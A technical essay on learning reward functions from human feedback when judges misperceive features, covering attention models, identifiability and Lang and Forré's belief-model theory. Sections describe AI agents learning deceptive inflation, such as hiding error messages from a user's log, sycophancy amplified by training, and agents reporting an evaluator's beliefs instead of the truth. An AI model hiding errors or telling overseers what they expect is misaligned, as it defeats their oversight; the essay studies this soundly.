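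The list of features therefore needs to include more than the things people value. The person with weights (2, 1, 0) doesn't care about tone, but their choices depend on it. If the list contains only correctness and brevity, omitted-variable bias makes the inferred weight on correctness roughly $1.2 + 0.8\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the slope of tone on correctness. That weight is 1.6 if correct answers tend to sound more assertive ($\delta = 0.5$) and 0.8 if wrong answers do ($\delta = -0.5$). Including tone in the list at least lets a developer see the false weight on it.

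### Random errors and uneven ones

Suppose the person's impression of correctness is right on average but off by a random amount each time, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Because correctness has a weight of 2, the errors on two answers add noise with a standard deviation of about 1 to the gap between their values. Like the unexplained part of a missing feature, this noise acts mostly as a higher temperature, and it shrinks all the weights by about 15%, to roughly (1.7, 0.85, 0). Random error in the learner's own scores does more harm because it distorts the proportions between the weights.

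This assumes that people take their impressions at face value. Someone who knows that their impressions are unreliable would discount them, as Gabaix (2017), in *Behavioral Inattention*, a review of research in economics, explains. If a quantity has a variance of $\sigma^2$ and the person's impression $s$ adds noise with a variance of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, their best estimate is

$$\lambda s + (1 - \lambda)\, d, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

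where $d$ is what they would have guessed without looking. If the noise varies as much as correctness itself, $\lambda$ is one half. Belief then moves by half a unit, on average, for every unit of true correctness, which makes correctness a half-seen feature. So a sensible response to random error can create a systematic one, and the weight on correctness falls relative to the weight on brevity.

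The matrix also assumes that beliefs change at the same rate across a feature's whole range. Suppose someone notices gross errors but not subtle ones, so they judge correctness accurately up to 0.6 and believe anything better is also 0.6. The learner infers the right weight of 2 if they compare answers from a weak chatbot, all below 0.6, but a weight of 0 if the answers come from a strong chatbot and are all above 0.6. With answers spread evenly from 0 to 1, it infers about 1.3. A company that collects new feedback on each new model would see the weight on correctness fall as its models improve, and might conclude that its users had stopped caring about accuracy.

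Differences between people have a similar effect. If half the judges see correctness accurately and the other half rely entirely on tone, the two groups' weights would be (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). A learner that pools their choices infers something close to (1, 1, 1), as if everyone liked assertive answers a little, when in fact nobody does.

### Neglect, misperception and indifference

The fifth premise, that choices follow perceived value, can fail in a way that looks the same in the data as a false belief. A person may see a feature accurately and care about it, but not think about it when choosing. In an example from Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a kitchen steers it well clear of the hot stove but, with so much to watch, doesn't always keep it away from people.

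They model this by putting an attention factor $\beta_i$, which can't be negative, on each feature inside the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i \big(f_i(A) - f_i(B)\big)\Big).$$

Neglect multiplies each feature's weight by an attention factor, from 1 for full attention down to 0, which removes the feature. A factor of 0.5 on correctness turns weights of (2, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 0), as does perceiving only half of the difference in correctness. In the matrix $M$, the attention factors are on the diagonal and every other entry is zero. We can't tell neglect from misperception by looking at choices alone, but we might by asking a direct question. If asked which answer is more correct, someone who neglected correctness could get it right, while someone who misperceived it would probably get it wrong.

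On its own, neglect can shrink a weight but can't move it to another feature. It can do so when people fill the gap with a guess. Gabaix writes a perceived value as

$$m \times \text{true value} + (1 - m) \times \text{default},$$

where $m$ is the attention someone pays and the default is whatever comes to mind without thinking. If the default is the same for every answer, it cancels out of comparisons and only the weight shrinks. But suppose people who don't check an answer assume it is as correct as it sounds. With $m$ at 0.6 and tone as the default, this formula gives the same mixture of 0.6 and 0.4 as before. A false belief about correctness can therefore be what remains when someone checks only part of an answer.

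Across the studies that Gabaix reviews, many of them about shoppers overlooking taxes and other added costs, average attention was 0.44, where 1 is full attention, and it was higher when more was at stake. If people judging chatbots gave that much attention to correctness and full attention to brevity, a weight of 2 on correctness would shrink to 0.88, and brevity would wrongly seem to matter more if its weight were between 0.88 and 2. The figure may not carry over to chatbots, but the example shows that attention doesn't have to be unusually low to reverse the order of two weights.

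A feature may also get a low weight because people care little about it. Researchers who study transport and consumer choices have tried to measure how many people ignore a feature by sorting them into two classes. Their model estimates the feature's weight in one class and fixes it at zero in the other. They then treat the share of people in the zero class as the share who ignored the feature, and one study of this kind implied that 90% of people ignored cost. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, point out that someone with a small weight may fit the zero class better than the class with the estimated weight.

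They tested this on three datasets by letting the model estimate the weight in both classes. The freer model fit the data clearly better, and for most features neither weight was zero. When they used another model that kept the zero class but let weights vary continuously among everyone else, the estimated share of people who ignored a feature fell substantially, in some cases to zero. They warn that the opposite error is also possible, because people who really do ignore a feature pull down its average weight in a model that doesn't allow for them.

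A low weight on safety could mean that people don't care much about safety, didn't think about it, or couldn't tell which output was safer. A developer should lower the priority of safety only in the first case, and even then might not want to.

### Attention that varies between comparisons

So far, attention has been the same in every comparison. Xing allows it to vary, so that the log-odds of a choice are

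$$\eta + \beta \times (\text{difference in value}),$$

where both $\beta$, the attention, and $\eta$, a default leaning such as a habit of picking familiar formats, can change from pair to pair. If $\beta$ is the same everywhere and there are no leanings, the learner only gets the scale wrong. Otherwise it can get the ranking wrong, even if the majority is right about every pair.

Xing gives an example with three outputs, the best, the middle and the worst, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. People choose the middle output over the worst 88% of the time because the difference is obvious. They choose the best output over either of the others only 60% of the time because its advantages are harder to notice. No set of scores fits all three percentages. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives scores of about 0.98 for the best output, 1.11 for the middle and 0 for the worst. The middle output scores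 higher than the best mostly because people chose it over the worst so often. The result also depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

Unlike a fixed matrix, uneven attention can sometimes be detected from the choices. If a single set of scores explained them, the log-odds would add up to zero around any loop of comparisons, such as best against middle, middle against worst and worst against best. Here they add up to 2. Xing looked for loops that don't add up to zero in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. In those votes, 4.2% of the pattern could not be explained by any set of scores, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance alone (p = 0.008).

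The excess is small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It may not come from attention, because the votes pool many users and many kinds of question, and different tastes can also produce loops. An experiment with a known right answer gives better evidence that attention or skill varies. In it, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and the sensitivity of their choices to the true difference varied sixfold from person to person.

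Xing also proves that choices alone can't separate values from attention and leanings. For any proposed values, some combination of attention and leanings reproduces the choice frequencies exactly. Other measurements, such as response times, can help. In the bar experiment, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the two bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave some information about the size of the gap that a single choice didn't. Even when attention is known, the minimum number of choices needed to tell which of two similar outputs is better grows with $1/\beta^2$, so halving attention quadruples that number.

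### Training on the distorted reward

A false weight on tone harms the person only when a more assertive tone comes at the expense of another feature. If a system can sound more assertive without getting worse in any other way, training will make it do so. The person will then overrate its answers, but the answers will be as good as before by the person's own weights. When the features conflict, the weights (1.2, 1, 0.8) reward the system for giving up 0.1 of correctness to gain anything over 0.15 of assertiveness, and each such trade makes the answer worse by 0.2 under the person's own weights.

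Suppose the squares of the three strengths can add up to at most 1, so that more of one feature eventually means less of another. The best answer for this person has strengths of 0.89, 0.45 and 0, and is worth 2.24. Training on the distorted weights produces an answer with strengths of 0.68, 0.57 and 0.46, worth 1.94, a loss of 13%. If the person relies entirely on tone, the strengths become 0, 0.45 and 0.89, and the answer is worth 0.45, a loss of 80%. The reward here is wrong even about familiar answers, whereas in the failures that Tien and colleagues found, the preferences were correct and the learned reward went wrong when training led to unfamiliar behaviour.

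Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave names to two kinds of behaviour that can result. They start from an identity:

$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimate} - \text{underestimate}.$$

At most one of the two errors is above zero for any given behaviour, but both can be positive on average over many behaviours. Lang and colleagues then compare a system trained on apparent value with the system that has the highest true value. In *deceptive inflation*, the trained system looks better to people than the best one, and they overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, people underestimate the trained system less than the best one, but its true value is lower. Neither definition requires the system to have any intention.

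They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever each system is best by its own standard but not by the other's, provided that the same behaviour always looks the same to the person. The trained system has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so by the identity, the overestimate minus the underestimate must have gone up. This means that either the overestimate rose or the underestimate fell.

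The person underestimates answer A by 0.56 and overestimates answer B by 0.32. Suppose a system that would have given answers like A learns to give answers like B. The person's overestimate rises from 0 to 0.32 while the system comes to look better, which is deceptive inflation. The same change is also overjustification, because the person's underestimate falls from 0.56 to 0 while the true value drops from 2.0 to 1.8. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on this work and uses a single measure, apparent minus true value, which here rises from −0.56 to 0.32.

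In one of the main examples from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs software for a user who sees only a log, and the agent can add a command that hides error messages. When the log doesn't mention one of the programs, the user can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the user isn't suspicious enough, the agent learns during training to hide errors, which is an example of deceptive inflation. In the second example, a successful installation produces no message by default, and the user would find a detailed log annoying. A user who is too suspicious will assume that no message means the agent skipped the installation, so the agent learns to produce the detailed log anyway, which is an example of overjustification.

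These examples are deliberately tiny and use simulated users. When the researchers trained agents on them, the point at which behaviour switched matched their calculations exactly in the first example and in all but four cases in the second. They also mention that a user's errors would cancel out on average if the user knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences. Apparent and true value would then agree, though such a user would hardly need to look at the log.

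The effect of a biased reward also depends on how strongly the system optimises it. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), optimisation can amplify a bias towards agreeing with the user but can't create one, so the bias must already be in the learned reward, which gets it from the judges. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more or less common depending on whether agreeing answers get a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. Strong optimisation favours the few answers with the highest rewards, which can reverse the direction. A small sample of average behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of heavy training.

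### How large the error can get

In the matrix model, small misperceptions cause small errors. The inferred weights differ from the true ones by $(M^{\top} - I)\,w$, where $I$ is the matrix of someone who sees everything accurately. If believed correctness were 0.96 times actual correctness plus 0.04 times tone, the inferred weights would be (1.92, 1, 0.08), and the error would be a tenth of the earlier one.

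Developers can't observe beliefs directly, only choices, and a model that predicts choices with small errors can still have large errors in its weights. Suppose that believed correctness is true correctness plus 0.4 times tone, and that the answers in each pair differ by only 0.1 in tone. Tone then changes the probability of a choice by at most 2 percentage points. The inferred weight on tone is still 0.8, and it will matter once training produces answers that differ more in tone.

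Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how inaccurate an inferred reward can be when the learner has a wrong model of the person and learns from their actions rather than from comparisons. They first showed that when actions can vary continuously, a large error is possible even if the model is almost right. For any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes and for whom those actions are the most likely ones, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

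They illustrate this with a single action that can be set anywhere from 0 to 1. The learner wants to find out which end the person prefers. The person behaves just as the learner assumes, except that if they prefer settings near 0, they also wildly overvalue a tiny band of settings next to 1. The learner sees them choose 1 and wrongly concludes that they prefer that end. Because the band is so narrow, the person's behaviour as a whole hardly differs from what the learner assumed.

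Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The bias has to sit exactly on the observed actions and nowhere near them, and a person like this would rarely choose from the band, so such data would rarely arise. Their second result rules these cases out by assuming that behaviour is *strongly log-concave* in the reward. Roughly, this means that if an action becomes less attractive as some part of the reward increases, it can't become more attractive again later. They also assume that the data would identify the true reward if the learner had the right model of the person. On average over datasets,

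$$\text{squared error in the reward} \leq \frac{2}{c} \times D,$$

where $D$ measures how much the person's real behaviour diverges from the learner's model of it, in the situations the person actually encounters, and $c$ measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to the reward.

This guarantees that a good enough model of people leads to a good reward, but how good depends on $c$. In the example with small differences in tone, if the answers are otherwise about equal, $D$ is only 0.0008 and $c$ is 0.0025. The bound is then 0.64, the square of 0.8, so it allows exactly the error that occurs. A low divergence is reassuring only if the data vary enough in every feature that people might misjudge.

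The assumption can also fail in less contrived cases than the dial. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up from the centre is the best action if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions don't hold could infer a very bad reward without knowing it. They also bound only the error in the reward, not the quality of the resulting behaviour, because in some environments a tiny error in the reward causes a large loss.

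Their experiments were more encouraging. In simple grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated people who were short-sighted, still learning the task or mistaken about how the world works. Small errors in the learner's model of these people led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. As the researchers moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred reward fell, with no sign of a sudden failure.

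Each of these tasks had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. The experiments therefore show that a learner with a slightly wrong model of people can get that number roughly right, but they couldn't show what happens when weight moves from one feature to another, as it does from correctness to tone.

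## When true weights can be recovered from mistaken judgements

The person with weights of (2, 1, 0) on correctness, brevity and assertive tone judges correctness partly by tone, so a learner that assumes their perception is accurate infers weights of (1.2, 1, 0.8). A learner that knew how this person forms beliefs could recover the true weights from these. Lang and Forré develop this idea into a general theory of when feedback based on false beliefs still determines a reward. They present definitions, proofs and small worked examples, but report no experiments.

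### Undoing a known mistake

The fitted weights are $M^{\top} w$, where the matrix $M$ records that this person's belief about correctness is 0.6 parts correctness and 0.4 parts tone. A learner that knows $M$ can solve for the person's own weights:

$$0.6\,w_1 = 1.2, \qquad w_2 = 1, \qquad 0.4\,w_1 + w_3 = 0.8.$$

Correctness must have a weight of 2, which explains all of the person's apparent liking for assertive answers, so tone gets a weight of 0. The learner then applies the weights (2, 1, 0) to the true strengths and ranks answer A above answer B, although the person usually picks B. It still uses the person's values while overriding their beliefs about the answers.

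The true weights can be recovered even when a person's beliefs are very wrong. If someone sees correct responses as incorrect and incorrect ones as correct, the learner only needs to flip a sign. The method fails when $M$ is *singular*, which means different weights can lead to exactly the same choices.

| How the person sees correctness | Inferred weights, assuming accurate perception | Weights that fit when the learner knows $M$ |
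|---|---|---|
| By half | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Partly confused with tone | (1.2, 1, 0.8) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Reversed | (−2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Not at all | (0, 1, 0) | ($k$, 1, 0) for any $k$ |
| Fully confused with tone | (0, 1, 2) | ($k$, 1, 2 − $k$) for any $k$ |

Someone who never perceives differences in correctness makes the same choices however much they care about it, so the learner can't recover the weight on correctness from those choices. If someone fully confuses correctness with tone, the learner can find out that the two weights add up to 2, but not what each one is.

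### The four parts of a human belief model

Lang and Forré don't need the matrix, because they allow beliefs to depend on what the person saw in any way at all. Their *human belief model* has four parts:

- **The feature set**, as before.
- **The true strengths.** For every behaviour the AI could produce, the model gives the strength $f(x)$ of each feature. They call this function the *ontology*.
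- **The believed strengths.** For everything the person could observe, the model gives the strength $g(o)$ that the person would believe each feature to have. They call this the *feature belief function*.
- **The permitted weights.** These are the weights the learner considers possible. They form a linear subspace, so adding two permitted sets of weights, or multiplying one by any number, gives another permitted set. A learner with no prior knowledge permits all weights.

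If two behaviours look the same to the person, as when a log omits an error, the person must believe the same thing about both.

The person's feedback on an observation is $w \cdot g(o)$, and the true value of a behaviour is $w \cdot f(x)$. Recovery is possible because both formulas use the same weights. The learner attributes the feedback to the features the person believed were present, $g(o)$, works out $w$, and then applies it to the actual features, $f(x)$.

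In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates four children's stories −3, 1, 0 and 4, and the learner recovers weights of −2, 2, 1 and −1. The features and strengths below are invented to fit those numbers.

| Story | Frightening scenes | Humour | Friendship | Moralising | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

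These are believed strengths, and each row gives one equation. The first three equations give the weights on frightening scenes, humour and friendship as −3, 1 and 0, each minus the weight on moralising. Substituting these into the equation for story 4 gives moralising a weight of −1, so the other three weights are −2, 2 and 1.

Suppose the person skimmed story 4 and missed most of its frightening scenes, whose true strength is 3. By the person's own weights, the story is worth −6 + 4 + 2 = 0, but they rated it 4. A learner that assumed their beliefs were true would fit the ratings with weights of about (−1.4, 2.6, 1.6, −1.6). It would understate how much this person dislikes frightening scenes and value the story at 4 instead of 0.

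### What the feedback leaves open

Four stories were enough here because of how their believed strengths differed. In general, let $F$ be a matrix with a row of true strengths for every possible behaviour, and $G$ a matrix with a row of believed strengths for every observation. The feedback is then $Gw$ and the true values are $Fw$. Lang and Forré show in four steps what the feedback can't determine.

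1. Take any other permitted weights $w'$ and call the change $d = w' - w$. Because the permitted weights form a subspace, $d$ belongs to it too.
2. The new weights give the same feedback exactly when $Gw' = Gw$, which means that $Gd = 0$.
3. Switching to the new weights changes the true values by $Fw' - Fw = Fd$.
4. Conversely, the learner can add any permitted $d$ with $Gd = 0$ to the person's weights and get permitted weights that explain the feedback equally well.

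The rewards that remain possible are therefore the true one plus any member of the set

$$\text{ambiguity} = \{\, Fd \;:\; d \text{ is permitted and } Gd = 0 \,\}.$$

The ambiguity is the image under $F$ of the permitted part of the kernel of $G$. It contains every difference between two reward functions that fit the same feedback.

The set contains $Fd$ rather than $d$ because some changes to the weights do not change the value of any behaviour. If a feature set included both an answer's length in words and its reading time at 200 words a minute, a penalty of 1 per 200 words would give every answer the same value as a penalty of 1 per minute. A person who understood this relation would give the same feedback either way. The ambiguity could then be zero and the reward fully determined, but the feedback would not show which feature carried the penalty. Recovering the individual weights therefore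 requires both zero ambiguity and that every permitted change of weights alters the value of at least one behaviour.

### When nothing is left open

A human belief model is *complete* when its ambiguity is zero, so the feedback determines the reward. By the formula, this happens exactly when every permitted change to the weights that leaves the feedback the same also leaves the true values the same.

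Lang and Forré's completeness theorem gives a sufficient condition that is easier to check. The believed strengths across all observations must *span* the true strengths of everything that can occur. In other words, the true strengths of any behaviour $x$ must be a weighted combination of lists of believed strengths:

$$f(x) = c_1\, g(o_1) + c_2\, g(o_2) + \dots + c_k\, g(o_k).$$

Taking the product with $w$ on both sides shows why this is enough:

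$$w \cdot f(x) = c_1\, (w \cdot g(o_1)) + \dots + c_k\, (w \cdot g(o_k)).$$

The left side is the value the learner has to find, and each bracket on the right is a piece of feedback it already has. For story 4, whose true strengths are (3, 2, 2, 0), the coefficients are 1.6, −0.8, −0.8 and 1.4. Multiplying the four ratings by these coefficients and adding the results gives −4.8 − 0.8 + 0 + 5.6 = 0, so the learner gets the story's true value without working out the weights.

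Without prior knowledge about the weights, the condition is also necessary. If the true strengths of some behaviour fell outside the span, some change of weights would alter that behaviour's value without changing the feedback.

The condition requires people's beliefs to vary across many outputs, but those beliefs need not be correct for any particular output. A person could misjudge every answer they saw and still reveal their weights, provided that the learner knew what they believed and that the features that matter seemed to them to vary separately from one another.

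### A vulnerability nobody noticed

Another of Lang and Forré's examples concerns code with a security vulnerability that the person fails to detect. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the features are whether a program does its job, with a weight of 3, and whether it has a vulnerability, with a weight of −5. The person rates two programs that both work, one of which has a hidden vulnerability. To the person, both seem to have strengths of (1, 0), so the person rates both 3.

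| Weights | Feedback on both programs | True value, safe program | True value, vulnerable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −5) | 3 and 3 | 3 | −2 |
| (3, 0) | 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 5) | 3 and 3 | 3 | 8 |

A reward that favours vulnerabilities fits this feedback perfectly, even though the learner knows exactly what the person believed. Rating more programs with undetected vulnerabilities wouldn't help, because each would add the same row to $G$.

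Lang and Forré then add an example in which the person notices the flaw. In the simplified version, a third program works but has a vulnerability that the person sees, so the believed strengths are (1, 1) and the rating is −2. This resolves the ambiguity, because the weight on vulnerabilities must be −5. The learner can now score the program whose vulnerability the person missed lower than the person did.

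One such case is enough only because the ratings are exact and the beliefs are known. The vulnerability also needn't be real. If the person had mistakenly believed that a safe program had a vulnerability, the believed strengths would again have been (1, 1), and the rating would have shown just as well how much they dislike vulnerabilities.

Lang and colleagues had found the same kind of gap a year earlier in their example of an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If a user who sees that log thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent was not set to hide errors, their feedback reveals only 0.9 times the value of a success without hiding plus 0.1 times the value of a success with hiding. A total of 5 could mean that both are worth 5, or that the first is worth 0 and the second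 50. The learner could therefore reward the agent for hiding errors even with a perfect model of the user. Their example with the optional detailed log does not have this ambiguity.

They tested both examples on a simulated user and gave the learner the user's exact beliefs and choice probabilities. Ordinary training, which treats apparent value as true value, produced the best behaviour in none of the four settings. Training that accounted for the user's limited view produced it in three.

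In the example with the optional log, ordinary training again led the agent to produce unwanted detailed logs when the user was suspicious, and to skip the installation when the user took silence to mean success. With the corrected method, the agent installed the software with the default settings in both cases. In the example with hidden errors, the ambiguity remained in both cases. The agent kept hiding errors in one and learned the best behaviour in the other, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

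This proof of concept used a handful of possible actions and no real people. It still shows that the theory can usefully distinguish cases where recovery may fail from those where it should succeed, because the one failure came where the theory allowed for it. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some of the rewards that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training does. Knowing people's beliefs therefore does not guarantee improvement when several rewards fit the feedback, and the researchers suggest looking for methods that act cautiously in that situation.

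### Prior knowledge in place of data

Besides collecting more feedback, a developer can remove ambiguity by permitting fewer weights. Lang and Forré show that such knowledge can replace data.

If the person had rated only the first three stories, the weights could be

$$(-2 + t,\; 2 + t,\; 1 + t,\; -1 - t)$$

for any number $t$, since whatever the other three weights gain, moralising loses. A developer might know from elsewhere that frightening scenes count against a story exactly as much as humour counts in its favour. Then $-2 + t$ must equal $-(2 + t)$, so $t$ is zero and three ratings do the work of four. The same approach can rescue the person who fully confuses correctness with tone. If the developer knows that tone itself has no value to them, the whole weight of 2 must belong to correctness, even though the person has never once perceived correctness.

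A false assumption can fit the ratings just as well as a true one. A developer who wrongly assumed that moralising doesn't matter would set $t$ to −1 and get weights of (−3, 1, 0, 0), which match all three ratings. Only the fourth story would reveal the mistake, because these weights predict a rating of −1 for it instead of 4.

The theory only covers knowledge of this kind if it can be written as an equation. "Vulnerabilities are bad" is an inequality, and the weights that satisfy it don't form a subspace. It would still help in the code example by ruling out the reward that favours vulnerabilities. But it wouldn't determine whether one vulnerability outweighs a working program, and a weight of −0.1 would still allow many vulnerabilities.

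### Comparisons instead of ratings

The theory so far assumes that people report the apparent value of an output as an exact number. Lang and Forré doubt that people can always do this, and in an appendix they extend the theory to comparisons.

Comparisons depend only on the differences between apparent values, so they cannot be used to detect a change of weights that shifts every apparent value by the same amount, including zero. Such a change would be harmless if it also shifted every true value equally, but when the person giving feedback has false beliefs, it may shift some true values more than others.

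The four stories show how this can go wrong. Weights of (−1, 3, 2, 3) give them apparent values of 2, 6, 5 and 9, each 5 higher than before, so the person would make the same choices with the same frequencies. But the new weights turn the person's dislike of moralising into a strong liking. The true values of the stories are −3, 1, 0 and 0 under the person's own weights, and 2, 6, 5 and 7 under the new ones. The frightening fourth story is therefore best under the new weights, although the second is best under the person's own.

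Lang and Forré avoid this by requiring *balanced* models, in which the feature strengths, whether true or believed, add up to the same total for every output. Adding 1 to every weight then raises the value of every output by that total, so nobody's ranking changes. The story example isn't balanced, because the believed strengths add up to 2 for three of the stories and 5 for the fourth.

Ordinary reward functions over episodes of a fixed length are balanced, since the features are the possible steps and every episode contains the same number of them. The earlier model of Lang and colleagues is also balanced, because people in it assign a probability to each sequence of events that could lie behind an observation, and these probabilities add up to 1. Lang and colleagues proved that comparisons determine the values in that model up to a constant and the ambiguity. Short lists of named features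 are not generally balanced, because an answer can be correct, brief and assertive at once, or none of these.

An unbalanced model doesn't always prevent recovery of the true weights. If the person also compared the four stories with a fifth that they believed had none of the four features, the fifth story's value would be zero under any weights, and this would determine the constant.

### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

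Recovering the true weights depends mostly on the assumption that the learner knows what people believe, but developers can't observe beliefs directly, and beliefs differ between judges. Lang and Forré try to relax this assumption with covering models, which only need to be broad enough to include a person's actual beliefs.

Lang and colleagues prove that in their earlier model, if the ambiguity is zero and the assumed beliefs are close enough to the real ones, the error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the beliefs. But the constant of proportionality depends on the beliefs, and it grows without limit as they approach the point where a feature goes unperceived.

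The three-feature example shows roughly how large the errors in the recovered weights can be. In each row below, the person's own weights are (2, 1, 0), and their belief about correctness mixes true correctness with tone. The learner assumes a slightly different mixture, except in the last row, where it corrects for a mistake the person doesn't make.

| Real share of correctness in the belief | Assumed share | Weights without correction | Weights after correction |
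|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | (1.2, 1, 0.8) | (2.18, 1, −0.18) |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | (0.2, 1, 1.8) | (4, 1, −2) |
| 1 | 0.6 | (2, 1, 0) | (3.33, 1, −1.33) |

An error of 0.05 in the assumed share of correctness that a person perceives does little harm when they perceive correctness reasonably well. When they perceive hardly any of it, the same error doubles the estimated weight on correctness and makes them appear to strongly dislike assertive answers, which is worse than making no correction. The learner divides the fitted weight on correctness by the assumed share, so a small share also amplifies random noise in the data. If the person perceives everything accurately, the correction is unnecessary and makes them appear to dislike a confident tone.

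Here too, more choices from the same person wouldn't reveal the errors, so evidence about beliefs has to come from another source, such as asking people how correct they think each answer is.

The model also has to include what a person believes their observations indicate, such as what they take citations to mean, and not just how many citations they saw.

### Additive values and accurate scores

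The theory still assumes that features add up with fixed weights. When they don't, the usual fix is to add a feature for the combination, but this is harder when people's beliefs are false or uncertain. For example, the reader with the phone values an answer only if it is both correct and brief, so the model needs the product of correctness and brevity as a feature. If the reader thinks an answer is equally likely to have both qualities or neither, their average belief is 0.5 for each. Multiplying these gives 0.25, but the chance of getting both qualities is 0.5. The learner therefore has to know what people believe about the combination, and can't work it out from what they believe about each quality separately.

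After recovering the weights, the learner still has to apply them to the true strengths, which Lang and Forré treat as given in their model. Their theory is meant for AI systems whose work people can't judge well. For such systems, a correct weight on correctness is of little use without a way to tell which outputs are correct.

Training a scorer on people's own verdicts would bring back their false beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) analyses an agent that has to say whether code is correct and learns from an evaluator who can't observe the answer. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent could learn to predict, every robustly capable agent (roughly, one that keeps doing well when conditions change) will report what the evaluator would conclude instead of the truth. The theorem applies to uncorrected feedback. A belief model can describe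 and correct predictable mistakes, but only if its builder can find out the truth without relying on the same evaluator.

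## Ways to reduce the mismatch or correct for it

A learner with an exact model of people's beliefs can often correct for their mistakes, but developers rarely have such a model. They can instead try to improve people's judgement before collecting feedback, build a rough model of people's beliefs, or estimate beliefs and reward weights together from the same feedback.

### Detecting features that people neglected

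Neglect is the easiest problem to start with because it can be detected in the data. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for it when a person demonstrates a task several times. The features the person isn't thinking about tend to vary much more between demonstrations than the ones they are controlling. For example, someone showing a robot arm how to carry a coffee cup may keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at a different distance on each attempt.

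How much variation counts as a lot depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate many robots, each rewarded for some features and not for others, and record how much each feature varies when it is rewarded and when it isn't. The learner compares the person's demonstrations with these records and picks the set of neglected features that best explains the demonstrations. Features that don't matter to anyone, such as the distance to an apple on the table, also vary widely, so a language model first removes those that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task.

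When a feature varies widely across demonstrations, the variation alone doesn't show whether the person overlooked the feature or doesn't care about it. The robot therefore names the feature in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. It then fits one set of weights to both batches. It assumes that the person paid little attention to the named feature in the first batch and a lot in the second, and the reverse for the other features.

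In simulations, this usually recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features. But neglecting a feature wasn't always harmful. When the simulated person ignored the arm's height above the table, attending to the other three features often produced a good height anyway.

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm. The researchers told them all four goals in advance and compared three ways of asking for more demonstrations. When people received an explanation naming the neglected feature, their extra demonstrations improved the behaviour chosen by the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst available trajectories. The extra demonstrations made the behaviour worse by 0.018 when people received no guidance, and by 0.016 when they had first watched the robot's current behaviour.

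The differences are statistically clear but small. Some of the benefit may come from the learner's assumptions about attention, which are justified only when the learner has access to what people were told to focus on. The explanation always named the right feature, so this study tested whether people can act on a correct diagnosis, not whether the robot can produce one.

### Asking better questions about them

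Asking for more demonstrations burdens someone who has already struggled to show the feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up paper, Merker and colleagues instead have the robot generate pairs of trajectories, so the person only has to choose one from each pair.

The robot first uses the earlier method to sort features into well taught, underspecified and irrelevant. It summarises what it inferred about the weights from the demonstrations as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a centre and a spread for each weight. It then edits this distribution.

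| Feature | Centre of the robot's estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | As inferred from the demonstrations | As inferred from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | Zero | As wide as the limits on the weights allow |
| Irrelevant | Zero | Narrow |

The middle row matters because demonstrations are misleading about a neglected feature. An ordinary learner takes the wide variation as evidence of a low weight and has to use its first questions to correct this mistake. After the edit, most of the robot's uncertainty is about the underspecified features, so the information-gain rule of Bıyık and colleagues picks pairs that differ in those features without further instruction.

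The robot can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those. When it interprets the answer, it sets the attention factor on every other feature to zero.

The researchers simulated two tasks, carrying a utensil near a stove and carrying a coffee cup past a laptop, with every choice of one or two underspecified features out of four. Averaged over the 20 cases, the edited estimate gave a reward 13.0% better than the standard method's after 5 questions and 11.3% better after 10. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features gained less. Much of the benefit therefore came from discarding misleading evidence in the demonstrations about neglected features.

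Discarding information is harmful when the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for an underspecified one, because it throws away a good estimate of that feature's weight and has to relearn the weight from the person's answers.

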